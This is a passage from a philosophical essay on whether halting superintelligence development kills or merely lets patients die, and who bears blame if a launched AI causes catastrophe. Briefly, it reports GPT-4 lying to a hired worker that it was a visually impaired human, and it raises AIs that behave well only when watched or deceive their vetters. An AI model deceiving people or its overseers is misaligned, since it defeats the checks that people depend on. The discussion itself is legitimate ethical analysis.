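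| Enforced delay | Killing, if the test covers aid that is not yet in place | Enabling | Doing harm if patients have a claim to the aid; otherwise unclear |

The accounts differ most over enforced delay because each emphasizes a different fact about it. McMahan emphasizes that the government is not the one providing the aid. Barry and Øverland emphasize that the patient dies from disease. Woollard's account depends largely on what already belonged to the patient. Someone who finds all three facts important has good reason to regard a ban as worse than declining to help but not as bad as poisoning people.

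### Refugees and the closed road

Wealthy countries already prevent people from reaching safety when they keep refugees out. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Refugees*, Bradley Hillier-Smith (2020) argues that these countries often do harm, whereas most philosophers who write about refugees treat them as bystanders who ought to help if they can do so without sacrificing much. Under an arrangement between European Union countries and Libya, for example, refugees who try to cross the Mediterranean end up in Libyan detention centres, where they face disease, rape and torture. He compares this to pushing someone off a platform in front of a train, which is doing harm even if the person who pushes didn't start the train.

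A ban on superintelligence more closely resembles what Hillier-Smith calls containment, in which states close the route to Europe and people remain in places where they were already in danger. The ban likewise does not put patients in the path of a disease. In the later paper *Does a State's Right to Control Borders Justify Harming Refugees?* (2023), he again counts containment as doing harm. But one of the definitions he relies on requires that a practice make people worse off, not merely allow them to be. Someone who thinks that closing a route only allows harm could accept this definition and still reject his conclusion.

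In *Refuge and Aid*, Victor Tadros (2022) argues more directly that keeping someone from saving himself is morally equivalent to harming him, because whoever does it becomes causally involved in his death. He supports this with a case in which a villain will kill thousands of people unless Renee either poisons Alf or keeps Bill, who has accidentally swallowed poison, from reaching a wild plant that contains the antidote. Tadros finds little or no moral difference between her options.

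Tadros limits this conclusion. The wild plant belongs to nobody, but people often need things that others have made. Suppose Fred, marooned on an island, has built a hut, and Lucy needs to shelter in it from wild animals. Tadros holds that if Fred keeps her out, he fails to help her but does not harm her. In a real case, a Ugandan woman with HIV asked to stay in Britain because the drugs she needed were unavailable at home. Tadros argues that if Britain refused her, it would likewise decline to help her but would not harm her.

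Superintelligence would be much more like Fred's hut than a wild plant, so Tadros's limit supports a laboratory that withholds its own system. But the limit has one exception that could also apply to a laboratory. Tadros thinks a country might harm migrants by excluding them if they could have looked after themselves on its land had nobody occupied it. By the same reasoning, a company that bought most of the world's advanced computer chips and left them idle might harm patients whom other developers would have cured.

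A government that imposes a ban is less like Fred than like a stranger who bars the door of the hut after Fred has invited Lucy in. Tadros is inclined to think that keeping people from a willing helper is equivalent to harming them, though he notes that philosophers dispute this. He is less sure when the help depends on what other people have built. In his example, a farmer, Betty, offers a job to Max, a poor man from a neighbouring island. Her fellow islanders built the roads and other infrastructure that make the job possible, and his arrival would leave one of them, Cara, worse off. Tadros doubts that Cara would harm Max by keeping him out.

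AI companies also depend on power grids, courts and universities that the public has paid for. A government could say that it was refusing to let them use these resources for a dangerous purpose. But if this argument rests on the resources alone, it covers too many cases. Surgeons also rely on public roads and often on public education, yet a government that forbade them to operate would plainly harm their patients. The argument is weaker still for a worldwide ban, since a government that forces a foreign company to stop cannot say that the company was using its roads. Cara's loss matters more in Betty's case. Other people could lose far more from a launch, because it might kill them.

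### Officials who forbid medicines

In "Responsibility and Regulation", a chapter of her 2017 book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues that officials at the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kill patients when they forbid drugs that would have saved them. One of her examples is Abigail Burroughs, who died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. Her doctor had suggested an unapproved drug, cetuximab, but it was available only to colon cancer patients in clinical trials. The FDA approved it for head and neck cancer in 2006.

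Flanigan accepts that killing is worse than letting die, and uses the distinction against regulators. She points out that if a government seizes and rations food so badly that people starve, its officials have killed them, even if nobody wanted a famine. The officials prevented people from buying food that others were willing to sell. She thinks that officials who enforce drug approval requirements do the same to people who want to buy medicine.

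Flanigan develops the argument with an example in which six hospital patients are dying of the same disease. They ask Mark to bring them a risky drug. He warns them that he expects it to cure one of them and kill another. If he delivers it, the drug will cure Peter and kill Patty. In one version, Gloria delays Mark on his way, and all six die of the disease. Flanigan says that Gloria has killed Peter, who never agreed to her interference. In the other version, Gloria only confirms that Mark's warnings are accurate, and the patients take the drug. Patty dies, but Mark has not violated her rights, because she agreed to the risk.

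*Autonomy without Warrant; Information without Guidance* (2017), a reply to Flanigan in Cato Unbound, points out that lifespans had already risen dramatically before most effective modern drugs existed, and have risen by only about ten years since. This affects how many people regulators might have killed, but not whether their actions count as killing. It is still a useful warning for superintelligence, because the cures superintelligence might produce are much more speculative than cetuximab was in 2001.

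Flanigan's argument is also harder to apply to superintelligence because the risks extend to people who haven't agreed to them. She treats killing as involving a violation of someone's right not to be harmed, and Gloria violates Peter's rights because Mark was doing nothing wrong. But Flanigan accepts that other people may interfere with a careless business, such as a mountain-biking company that neglects its equipment, even when its customers have agreed to the ordinary risks of the sport. Suppose Mark's drug were a gas that could spread from the six patients' room and kill everyone in the city. He would have no right to release it just because the six had agreed. Gloria would violate nobody's rights by stopping him, so by Flanigan's criteria she would not have killed Peter.

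So people who use her argument against a ban on superintelligence must first show that the launch would not wrongly endanger others. They cannot prove that the ban is unjustified by calling it killing, because on her account it is killing only if it violates someone's rights.

### Stopping a dangerous rescuer

Supporters of a ban can answer the charge of killing by saying that they are defending people against a rescuer whose method endangers everyone. Foot's hospital case shows why this reply is appealing. Doctors could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would kill a man in another room. If a porter locked the equipment away and the five died, few people would say that the porter had killed them. The doctors had no right to make the gas, and the five had no claim to be saved at the other man's expense.

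The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, sees himself as something like the man in the other room. In *Full speed ahead*, a response to papers by Bostrom and Amodei, he writes that the race towards superintelligence may kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. If his fears are justified, he can reasonably ask a government to protect him.

But the fumes in Foot's case were certain to kill. If they had only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the man's room, the porter should have left the equipment alone, and the families of the five could justly blame him for the deaths. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on how likely and serious the danger is, and on how much of it a ban would remove.

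About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a one-year halt would result in the deaths of at most 0.8% of the people now alive. To save more lives than were lost, the halt would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.8 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to reduce it by about 8 points, and a thirty-year halt by about 23. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, the reductions would have to be ten times as large, so even a one-year halt would have to reduce the risk by 8 points.

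Many supporters of a halt believe the danger easily exceeds these figures. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, propose an international halt on frontier AI. They think the halt might have to last decades, but they also think building superintelligence soon would by default lead to a loss of control over AI, and probably to human extinction. Someone who put the whole danger at 5% could not justify a thirty-year halt by this calculation. Even if the halt removed all the danger, it could last only about six years before it led to more deaths than it was likely to prevent.

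The calculation treats the two kinds of death alike, but whether a ban counts as killing can affect whether it is justified. Suppose, for illustration, that killing one person is as hard to justify as allowing five to die. If a ban kills patients, while a government that permits a launch only allows the developer to kill, a one-year halt would have to reduce the danger by about 4 percentage points. If the ban only allows patients to die, and the government shares responsibility for a launch it permits, a reduction of less than 0.2 points would be enough. The ban is therefore justified either way for someone who believes a year of safety research would remove 10 points of risk, but for someone who expects it to remove one point, the answer depends on whether the ban counts as killing.

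Even killing may be permissible when enough is at stake. In Tadros's example, Renee may have to keep Bill from his antidote to save thousands of people. Hillier-Smith notes that harming innocent people might be justified if it saves many others from equal or greater harm or prevents a moral catastrophe, although the justification must be substantial. Whether smaller gains can justify harm is more controversial. Barry and Øverland think it plainly wrong for someone to remove a rock to save his own limb from one runaway cart if this lets another cart kill an innocent person, but Woollard does not think this is plain. A ban would protect people's lives, so its supporters do not need to settle that case, but they need good evidence that lives are in danger.

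A ban is easier to defend than the porter's act because the people it protects are mostly the same people it harms. A healthy thirty-year-old loses some chance of a cure and gains some protection from catastrophe, but a patient with three months to live has almost nothing to gain. Some relatives of dying patients would still accept the ban. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an essay about what is lost by slowing AI down, considered the question while his or her wife was dying and concluded that the balance favoured caution even if people like her could not benefit. Other patients may feel differently, and nobody else can accept the ban on their behalf.

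Defence of others also requires that the force used does some good and that no milder measure would be enough. A ban that only the most careful developers obeyed might lead to deaths without making anyone safer, since a less careful rival could build the same system a few months later. And if inspections or limits on what a system may do would remove most of the danger, a government that chose a complete halt would have little justification for the additional deaths.

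### Medical AI during a halt

Narrower AI could still advance medicine during a halt on superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helps researchers study diseases and look for drugs but has no general power to act in the world. The halt that Barnett and Scher propose applies to frontier systems, and they list the delay to AI's benefits among its disadvantages. The more that specialised medical systems could achieve during such a halt, the fewer deaths its supporters would have to justify. If these systems delivered half of the medical progress that superintelligence would have brought in the same years, the necessary reduction in risk would also fall by half, from 0.8 points to 0.4 for each year of delay.

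It is hard to say whether narrower AI systems could deliver that much. Some supporters of acceleration expect specialised tools to do far less for human health than general-purpose AI that can replace human workers across the economy, because medical progress depends on much more than biology. But another commenter on *The costs of caution* argued that the number of researchers often isn't what limits medical progress, so even hundreds of millions of artificial researchers would bring diminishing returns. If clinical trials and manufacturing are the main obstacles, superintelligence might have only a modest lead over narrower systems in the first years. There is little evidence for either claim, and a superintelligence might find ways to speed up the trials themselves.

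Continued medical research would also change what a halt does to patients. A government that closed one road to a hospital because a bridge was unsafe, but kept another open, could justify its decision to an injured driver much better than a government that closed both. She might still die because the open road was slower, but the government could point out that the bridge was dangerous and that it had left her another way to reach the hospital.

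The two roads may be hard to separate in practice. Many medical tools grow out of general AI models, and a system that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. A ban on research into better algorithms, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, could slow medical systems that pose no threat themselves. A government would have to show, for each such restriction, that the research it stopped could help someone build superintelligence. If it could not show this, the comparison with the surgeon at gunpoint would be fair, because the government would have stopped a rescuer who endangered nobody.

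## The case that the distinction should not decide the timing

A cancer patient who dies during a pause and a healthy woman killed by a failed superintelligence both lose their lives, and each might have lived if the developer had chosen a different date. Consequentialists, who believe that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, conclude that the choice of date should not depend on whether the developer would be doing harm or allowing it. On their view, the developer should estimate the possible outcomes of each date, weigh them by their probability and choose the date with the best total.

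### The child in the bath

The philosopher James Rachels attacked the doctrine of doing and allowing in a classic 1975 article on euthanasia. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rachels designed the cases to be exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and he invited readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, so if typical killings are worse, something else about them must explain it. If he is right, people who condemn a reckless launch more than an equally reckless delay would have to say what else makes the launch worse.

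Some philosophers deny that the cases are properly matched. Scott Hill points out that Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, whereas Smith could not have merely let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds the boy drowning and kills him instead of letting him drown, and thinks this man behaves worse than either of the others. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith afterwards, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life.

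Shelly Kagan, who also criticizes the doctrine, objects to Rachels's method because it assumes that a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise the same. That would be true if each factor added a fixed amount to the wrongness of an act, but factors might instead combine by multiplication, for example. Doubling a volunteer's hourly rate makes no difference because the rate is zero. Similarly, if killing needs a stronger justification than letting die, the difference will not show when neither man has any justification. Kagan adds that someone could describe another matched pair in which the killing seems far worse. If one pair were enough to settle the general question, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not.

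The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* lists philosophers who still defend matched pairs, but Kagan seems right that a single pair proves little. Foot's drivers show at most that the distinction matters when one person stands between a rescuer and five others. A launch, by contrast, endangers nearly everyone it might help, and nobody knows who would die. If a factor can matter in one setting and not in another, the doctrine's defenders have to explain why the distinction still matters in a setting as different as a launch.

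### What the distinction consists in

Jonathan Bennett attacked the doctrine by asking what the distinction amounts to. In *Morality and Consequences*, he described it as the difference between "because he did" and "because he didn't". Roughly, his test counts the ways a person could have behaved at the time. If someone pours salt on a slug and it dies, he has made it die, because most of the other things he could have done would have left it alive. If he fails to move the slug out of the path of a car, he has allowed it to die, because it would still have died if he had done almost anything else. On this account, it is hard to see why the distinction should matter morally, since the number of alternatives that would have led to the same death seems irrelevant to how bad the death is or how much the person should have tried to avoid it.

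Bennett had another explanation for why killing seems worse. Most of us can easily avoid killing people, whereas saving someone may be difficult, and it is worse to contribute to a harm that one could easily have avoided. He saw no moral difference between killing and letting die when they are equally hard to avoid. By this standard, a laboratory that cannot yet make its system safe has a good excuse for the deaths that occur while it delays, since preventing them would require solving a problem that nobody has solved. It loses the excuse once it has a safe system that it could release with a single decision. Bennett's test also classes a legislature that bans AI with a developer who launches it, because most of what the legislators could have done would not have produced a ban. So even if his distinction did matter, it would not favour enforced delay.

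Bennett's analysis has well-known problems. In a variant of Howard-Snyder's SS officer case, an assassin's colleague will shoot the victim if the assassin hesitates. The victim will die almost whatever the assassin does, so by Bennett's test the assassin merely allows the death, even though he fires the fatal shot. If the analysis misses what people mean by killing, the distinction they care about may still matter. Woollard has also argued that even Bennett's version of the distinction is morally relevant.

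McMahan's doubt about the distinction applies however the distinction is analyzed. In his 1993 article, he asks us to consider everything good that a human life contains, and then to imagine someone who must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how the agent acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost if the two die. With superintelligence, the extra lives could number in the millions. Suppose a developer could launch on a date when it would probably kill one million people, or wait until a date by which three million would have died of disease. Someone who prefers the later date because those deaths are only allowed must explain why the distinction justifies two million more deaths.

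Quinn and Woollard would answer that McMahan is comparing the wrong things. In their view, the ban on killing protects a person's authority over their own life and body, and has little to do with how the agent acts. This is a serious answer, but a difficulty remains. The two million also had lives and bodies, and the more of them there are, the harder it is to believe that the authority of one million people should settle the matter.

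### Who counts when only outcomes matter

Consequentialists use the same method to choose the date but reach different answers, largely because they disagree about whose lives count. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) cites a 2013 calculation by Bostrom, according to which reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. An existential catastrophe is one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The figure is so high because the future could contain an enormous number of people. By that estimate, a one-year halt, which would lead to at most 62 million deaths, would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point. If only people now alive count, the halt would have to reduce the risk by up to 0.8 percentage points, more than a million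 times as much.

One supporter of faster AI argues, in an online essay, that this case for delay depends on favouring the human species. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to enjoy the future, but AIs that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. A strict utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter who has it, should not assume that such a future would be worse. The writer accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but thinks that for them the benefits of faster progress outweigh a risk of extinction below about 15%. One critic objected that AIs would probably not care about what humans value, and the writer replied that this assumed a human-centred viewpoint. The writer also argued that an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than ours, and that we have too little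 evidence to assume either.

That uncertainty could be a reason to wait. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI's safety should take priority over its moral goals when the two conflict and the risk is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that safety measures are typically reversible, while harms such as extinction are not. A pause is reversible in this sense, because a government can end it if it learns that the danger was small. This argument for caution appeals only to outcomes. Its strength depends on how quickly the pause produces better evidence, because the deaths that occur during the pause are also irreversible.

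The same writer discussed the doctrine directly in another online exchange. A critic had called it a "deontological nightmare" for AI laboratories to risk eight billion lives on their own judgement. (Deontologists believe that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome.) The writer replied that the distinction between acts and omissions was not very compelling, "especially in this context", but did not explain why the context weakened it. The reply also made clear that the writer gives extra weight to people who exist now, alongside a broader utilitarian concern for everyone.

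Other arguments for acceleration rely on the distinction that this writer rejects. Comparing a ban to a gun at a surgeon's head works only if blocking a rescue is much worse than choosing not to attempt one. If doing and allowing are morally equal, a patient who dies because a government banned a cure has no greater complaint than one who dies because a talented biologist became a banker. An advocate of acceleration could still use both arguments by rejecting the distinction themselves and telling opponents who accept it that it counts against a ban as well as against a launch. They could also oppose bans because coercion has bad effects, such as the powers it gives to governments. But they could not treat the use of force itself as an additional reason against a ban and also claim that only the number of deaths matters.

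### The argument from everyday harm

MacAskill and Mogensen, philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argue that the doctrine has absurd consequences even in ordinary life. Suppose someone drives to the supermarket and slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that a single drive may not have this effect, but think it creates a significant risk of doing so.

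Everything that child and its descendants later do is partly a result of the drive. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so there is roughly one fatal accident for every hundred motorists. As the effects spread through later generations, the driver can expect to have caused many deaths. She can also expect to have prevented about as many, because some of the people who never existed would have been dangerous drivers.

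MacAskill and Mogensen explain why a believer in the doctrine cannot easily say that the lives saved cancel out the lives lost. Foot's driver runs over one person to rescue five others. The doctrine cannot forbid this just by holding that killing is worse than letting die, because the driver also saves five people. It must also hold that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. If saving five people cannot make up for killing one, then saving one person in the distant future cannot make up for killing another in the distant future.

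MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll them, you will gain a dollar. A low score will save someone's life and a high score will kill someone, and you have no idea which is more likely. Most deontologists would say you should not roll the dice, and MacAskill and Mogensen think a trip to the shops is much the same as rolling them.

The defender might reply that benefits we bring about should also count for more than benefits we merely allow. MacAskill and Mogensen test this with a case in which you have one vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people whom you cannot reach. You should clearly hand it over, so saving people yourself does not carry enough extra moral weight to offset the extra weight against killing them.

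Suppose that a death counts five times as much if you cause it as if you allow it, and that a life saved counts once either way. If driving to buy milk causes one death and saves one life, the total is −5 + 1 = −4. If you stay at home, you allow one death and one rescue, so the total is −1 + 1 = 0. Since these remote effects far outnumber the immediate ones, the benefit of buying milk cannot make up the difference. The doctrine would therefore require people to do as little as possible. Similarly, D'Alessandro writes that it is unclear whether an AI could do anything if it had to avoid ever causing harm.

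### Ways out of paralysis

One response, recommended by the philosopher James Lenman, is to ignore consequences that nobody can foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say which consequences those are. If we could disregard every outcome below a certain probability, we could press a button with just under that chance of killing a million people as readily as one with the same chance of killing a single person. A long and obscure chain of events also doesn't stop an act from counting as killing. If you press a button on a box full of unknown machinery, knowing that someone in the audience will die as a result, and she does, you have killed her.

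Charlotte Unruh offers a more promising reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). She argues that, other things being equal, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it if the act, judged in advance, does not increase anyone's risk of harm. The trip to the supermarket may lead to somebody's death in 2090, but beforehand it was just as likely to save that person. A reckless driver, by contrast, puts other people on the road in more danger.

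The hardest case for a reply of this kind comes from Kamm. A town considers buying a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance would make everyone safer on balance. MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would still be wrong. People who share that intuition will find it hard to exempt every act that leaves nobody at greater overall risk. They could instead exempt only acts whose harmful effects are too obscure to assign to anyone, which would exempt the trip to the shops but not the ambulance.

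*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the strict ban should cover only harm that people intend or use as a means to their goals. This narrower ban would not rule out driving to the supermarket, since drivers don't intend the accidents their trips may cause in the next century. But the post notes that it would also fail to rule out running over one person as a side effect of saving five, which most deontologists think is wrong. Its author suspects that our intuitions mainly depend on how vivid the victim is. If so, the doctrine may be no better justified when the victim is lying on the road than when the victim is a statistic in the far future.

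A forum essay, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, compares driving with having a child. Parents help to cause everything their child and later descendants do, so a ban on doing harm that was strong enough to forbid driving would also forbid parenthood. Most deontologists think parenthood is permissible, so they probably don't accept so strong a ban. They might say, for example, that the good in most lives greatly outweighs the harm. That reply alone would not be enough. If the harm we do is given a weight of five, enough future benefits could still give the drive a positive total, but staying at home would have a higher one because similar benefits would occur anyway. The deontologist would also have to say that people may sometimes do what they have less moral reason to do.

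MacAskill and Mogensen propose a different escape, which is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future. The objection in the forum essay is that, by their own reasoning, this would make matters worse, because anyone who helps humanity survive for another million years becomes a cause of all the harm that people do to one another in that time.

### Launching, halting and paralysis

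At full strength, the paralysis argument counts against an enforced halt as well as a launch. Enforcing a halt would require legislators to pass laws, inspectors to travel and companies to move staff to other work, all of which would change who is born. A launch would probably change the future even more. But nobody knows which would cause more unforeseeable harm, so those harms are not a useful basis for choosing the date.

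Unruh's exemption would not necessarily cover the known danger of a launch. Launching a risky system might lower the chance of death for a woman with terminal cancer and raise it for her healthy daughter. The developer would then need the stronger justification because of the risk to the daughter. A halt could protect the daughter but leave her mother with less hope. If stopping the developer counts as doing harm, the government would need the stronger justification because of the risk to the mother. Unruh's reply could exempt either side from the doctrine only if that side's choice made nobody less safe.

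O'Brien's suggestion would free both sides from the strict ban. A developer who launches to cure disease does not intend to kill anyone, and a government that halts the launch does not intend patients to die. Both would still have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the harms they foresaw, but that is nearly the test a consequentialist would apply. So a deontologist who avoids paralysis in this way gives up most of the case for treating the launch more strictly than the delay.

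Unruh's reply seems better, because it explains why a shopper may drive to the supermarket but may not drive recklessly. If the reply succeeds, the paralysis argument defeats only a very broad version of the doctrine, in which every harm traceable to an act counts against that act. A narrower version, which covers acts that increase people's risk, could still apply to a dangerous launch.

### Choosing by outcomes and blaming by the distinction

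Some people may accept that outcomes should decide the date but still feel that a developer who launches too early deserves more blame than one who launches too late. They could hold that the distinction has no role in the choice but helps determine blame afterwards. This middle view reverses Quinn's position that the distinction bears on justification far more than on blame. Kamm's test fits the middle view quite well, because it concerns what we may do to Smith and Jones once the boy is dead.

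The philosopher Camilla Colombo gives some support to the view that the distinction between doing and allowing harm should not decide the timing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying people who are especially responsible for harm. The rule is reliable in standard cases but less so in cases that are unusual or lack detail, and launching a superintelligence would be very unusual. After a catastrophe, investigators might also be able to read the developer's test results and internal messages, which are better evidence of what it knew and controlled than any rule of thumb.

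Even on the middle view, the distinction could not justify blaming someone who chose well. Suppose the evidence favours a launch in 2040, and an official who launches that year causes a disaster. If outcomes alone should decide the date, she made the right choice, and it would be unfair to blame her on the grounds that she killed people rather than let them die. The distinction could affect only how much we blame people who chose badly. If one official launched in 2035 and another waited until 2045, and both mistakes had the same expected death toll, then on the middle view we could blame the first official more.

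Whether the middle view is reasonable depends on why the distinction matters. If killing someone is worse because it shows less respect for the victim, the difference lies in the official's attitude and could affect blame without affecting the best date. The 2035 official would then deserve more blame only if she had shown such disrespect, which an honest mistake about the evidence might not show. But if people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved, as Quinn and Woollard believe, they have that claim before any launch. An official who ignored it when she chose the date could not make up for this by accepting more blame later. People who accept this defence of the doctrine therefore cannot accept the middle view.

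Samuel Scheffler offers another reason to apply the distinction to choices as well as to blame. He argues that people who hold themselves to moral requirements already take special responsibility for what they do, as opposed to what they allow, and that the requirements themselves must reflect this. A morality that told people only to produce the best outcome would treat their agency as a tool, whereas when we blame someone, we do not ask whether blaming them will do any good. A consequentialist can reply that a rule for choosing and a practice of blaming have different purposes, so they need not have the same structure. Philosophers have criticised Scheffler's argument, and even if it succeeded, it would show only that some distinction of this kind matters, not that it matters enough to change a launch date.

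The middle view also faces a practical problem. If an official expects five times as much blame for each death she causes as for each death she allows, she has a strong personal reason to wait beyond the date that would save the most lives. To prevent this, a government would have to judge her by the evidence she had when she decided, and investigate long delays as thoroughly as failed launches.

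## Who is responsible when an empowered AI causes the catastrophe

If a company launches a lethal superintelligence, the deaths may come months later, from plans that no human made or approved. A company accused of killing people might reply that somebody else chose to do it, as a shopkeeper would after selling a knife to a murderer. This reply works only if an AI's choices count in the way that a murderer's do.

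### Whether the AI's choices break the chain

When a sane adult commits a crime, people tend to treat his decision as the start of a new chain of causes. If he kills someone, the shopkeeper who sold him the weapon is a cause of the death in the broad sense, but she has at most enabled the killing.

Most writers on the subject deny that an AI can take the murderer's place. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, report a consensus that AI systems still lack the kind of agency that moral or legal responsibility requires. They themselves argue that such systems are not voluntary actors because they cannot choose to act otherwise. If so, the system's plans are part of the sequence of events that the launch starts, much as a boulder's path is part of what a push starts, so the developer does harm rather than allowing it.

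That consensus concerns present systems, and a superintelligence might understand what it was doing better than any human murderer. The shopkeeper's reply would still be weak coming from a developer. She had no part in shaping her customer, whereas the developer built the system and chose the training that gave it its goals. A man who trains a child to shoot and sends him into a crowd is much harder to excuse than a shopkeeper, even though the child decides where to aim.

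A developer who launches the system seems more like someone who pushes a cart than someone who removes a rock from the path of a rolling one, because there is no runaway process to unblock before the launch. Other people who delegate to the system are less directly involved in the harm. A minister who later gives the running system control of the power grid did not start it. She is more like a man who hands his car keys to a drunk friend, because she enables whatever the system does with the grid. A regulator who could have stopped both the developer and the minister but did nothing has only allowed the harm.

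### A machine, a tiger and a police chief

People have long blamed one another for starting dangerous machines, letting animals loose and appointing dishonest people. Each case can serve as a model for blaming those who delegate power to AI, but the cases differ in what the delegator must have foreseen and controlled to be at fault.

The person who starts a machine has no other agent to blame for what it does. She is culpable if she knew, or could have found out, that it might fail in roughly the way it did, and could have tested it, guarded it or left it off. A manager is to blame for a worker's crushed hand if she started the press with a broken guard, but not if the press had passed every inspection and shattered because of an invisible flaw in the steel.

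Animals act on their own impulses. A woman who lets a tiger out in a town cannot know whom it will attack, and she loses control of it as soon as it leaves the cage. She is still to blame for an attack if she knew that tigers attack people and could have kept the cage shut. With tamer animals, what the owner can foresee depends on the animal's history. The owner of a placid dog has an excuse the first time it bites someone, but a much weaker one the second time. Many legal systems make the keeper of a wild animal pay for the damage it does even if she took every care, but having to pay does not necessarily mean she is to blame.

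An official, by contrast, understands his instructions and can refuse the post. If a mayor appoints a police chief who turns to murder, the chief bears most of the blame. The mayor shares it if she ignored his record, gave him powers that nobody could check or kept him on after complaints came in. She is to blame only if she had reason to doubt his character and controlled his appointment, supervision or dismissal.

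Like the police chief, an AI with broad authority can interpret vague instructions and make long plans, and it may behave well only while people are watching. A test of OpenAI's GPT-4, published in 2023, gave an early hint of this. The model needed a human worker to solve a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When he asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, though the testers had nudged it towards hiring him and had prompted it to reason about its answer. Because an AI might lie to the people vetting it, which a tiger cannot do, a developer needs the precautions of a careful mayor as well as a strong cage.

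In *The Start Button Problem*, the legal scholar Vincenzo Calderonio (2025) argues that an AI takes over none of the responsibility for a task it is given, because it cannot decline. Someone who delegates a task normally passes on responsibility for it because the other person accepts it. If the delegator forces the other person to do it, the responsibility stays with the delegator. Blame would therefore not divide between the developer and the AI as it does between the mayor and the police chief, and the tiger case is the better guide to how much the developer must have foreseen. The developer need not have known how the system would kill people, as long as it knew that such systems might.

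### The start button

Calderonio's main argument begins with a car factory that runs without workers once someone presses a button to start each cycle. The first cycle goes to plan, and the person who pressed the button is plainly responsible for the car. In the second, a part is missing, but the robots carry on by making a substitute from other parts, and they produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, because their program provided for such adaptation from the start. Even a factory that could make any object on request would stand idle until somebody pressed the button and named the object. Humans are different, he thinks, because they act without any such trigger and can resist the triggers they receive, as a man can stay in bed after his alarm clock wakes him.

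Calderonio applies this to a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it kills the wrong person. The commander could have left the weapon off, and he knew it might make mistakes when acting by itself. Calderonio holds him responsible because activating the weapon was the last human decision that contributed to the death.

This seems right about the commander, but the commander's responsibility has little to do with the start button. The woman who opened the tiger's cage is to blame even though a tiger has no start button. She is responsible because she exposed other people to a danger she knew about, and a developer would be responsible for the same reason, whether or not its system was a genuine agent.

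The person who presses the button may also be the wrong one to hold responsible. If a technician starts the system at nine o'clock on the chief executive's orders, she performs the last human act before the catastrophe, but he made the important decision. The button could also give humans very little control, because a superintelligence with authority to run continuously and start copies of itself might need someone to press it only once. Calderonio accepts that this control would disappear if a system no longer needed anyone to activate it. He also concedes that when harm appears months or years after someone presses the button, that person's responsibility does not fit easily into the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

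### What nobody could foresee

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposing worry, which he called the responsibility gap. He argued that if a machine learns for itself, nobody may have enough control over what it does to take responsibility for it. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers of an autonomous machine to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Calderonio replies that children outgrow their dependence on their parents, whereas an AI always depends on people for its instructions. That reply is good for a system that people can switch off but much weaker for a superintelligence that has escaped their control, which is the case where blame would matter most.

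People who launch an AI and then lose control of it are still responsible for launching it. Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for its use in war if that use was reasonably foreseeable, even if they never intended it. They imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Someone who sets it off without ever having heard of it is not to blame for the death. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame even if he refuses to think about where it will land, because he could have foreseen the harm.

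A developer of superintelligence is much more like the rock-thrower. Researchers have warned publicly that such a system might kill everyone, and the heads of the leading companies discuss the danger too. The developer cannot foresee the details of a catastrophe, but the woman with the tiger could not foresee the details of the harm either.

Some gap in responsibility may remain. Suppose a company tested its system for years, outside experts agreed that the danger was negligible, and the system then failed in a way that nobody had imagined. Billions of people might die without anyone deserving much blame. This problem isn't unique to machines, since careful surgeons also lose patients through no fault of their own. The bigger concern is that a company could try to widen the gap by leaving dangerous capabilities untested, so that it could later say it had not known about them. Trusilo and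 Danks's standard rules out this excuse, because a reasonable developer would have run the tests. They also allow that precautions can lessen a developer's responsibility, which gives it a reason to look for dangers.

### The infected rescuer

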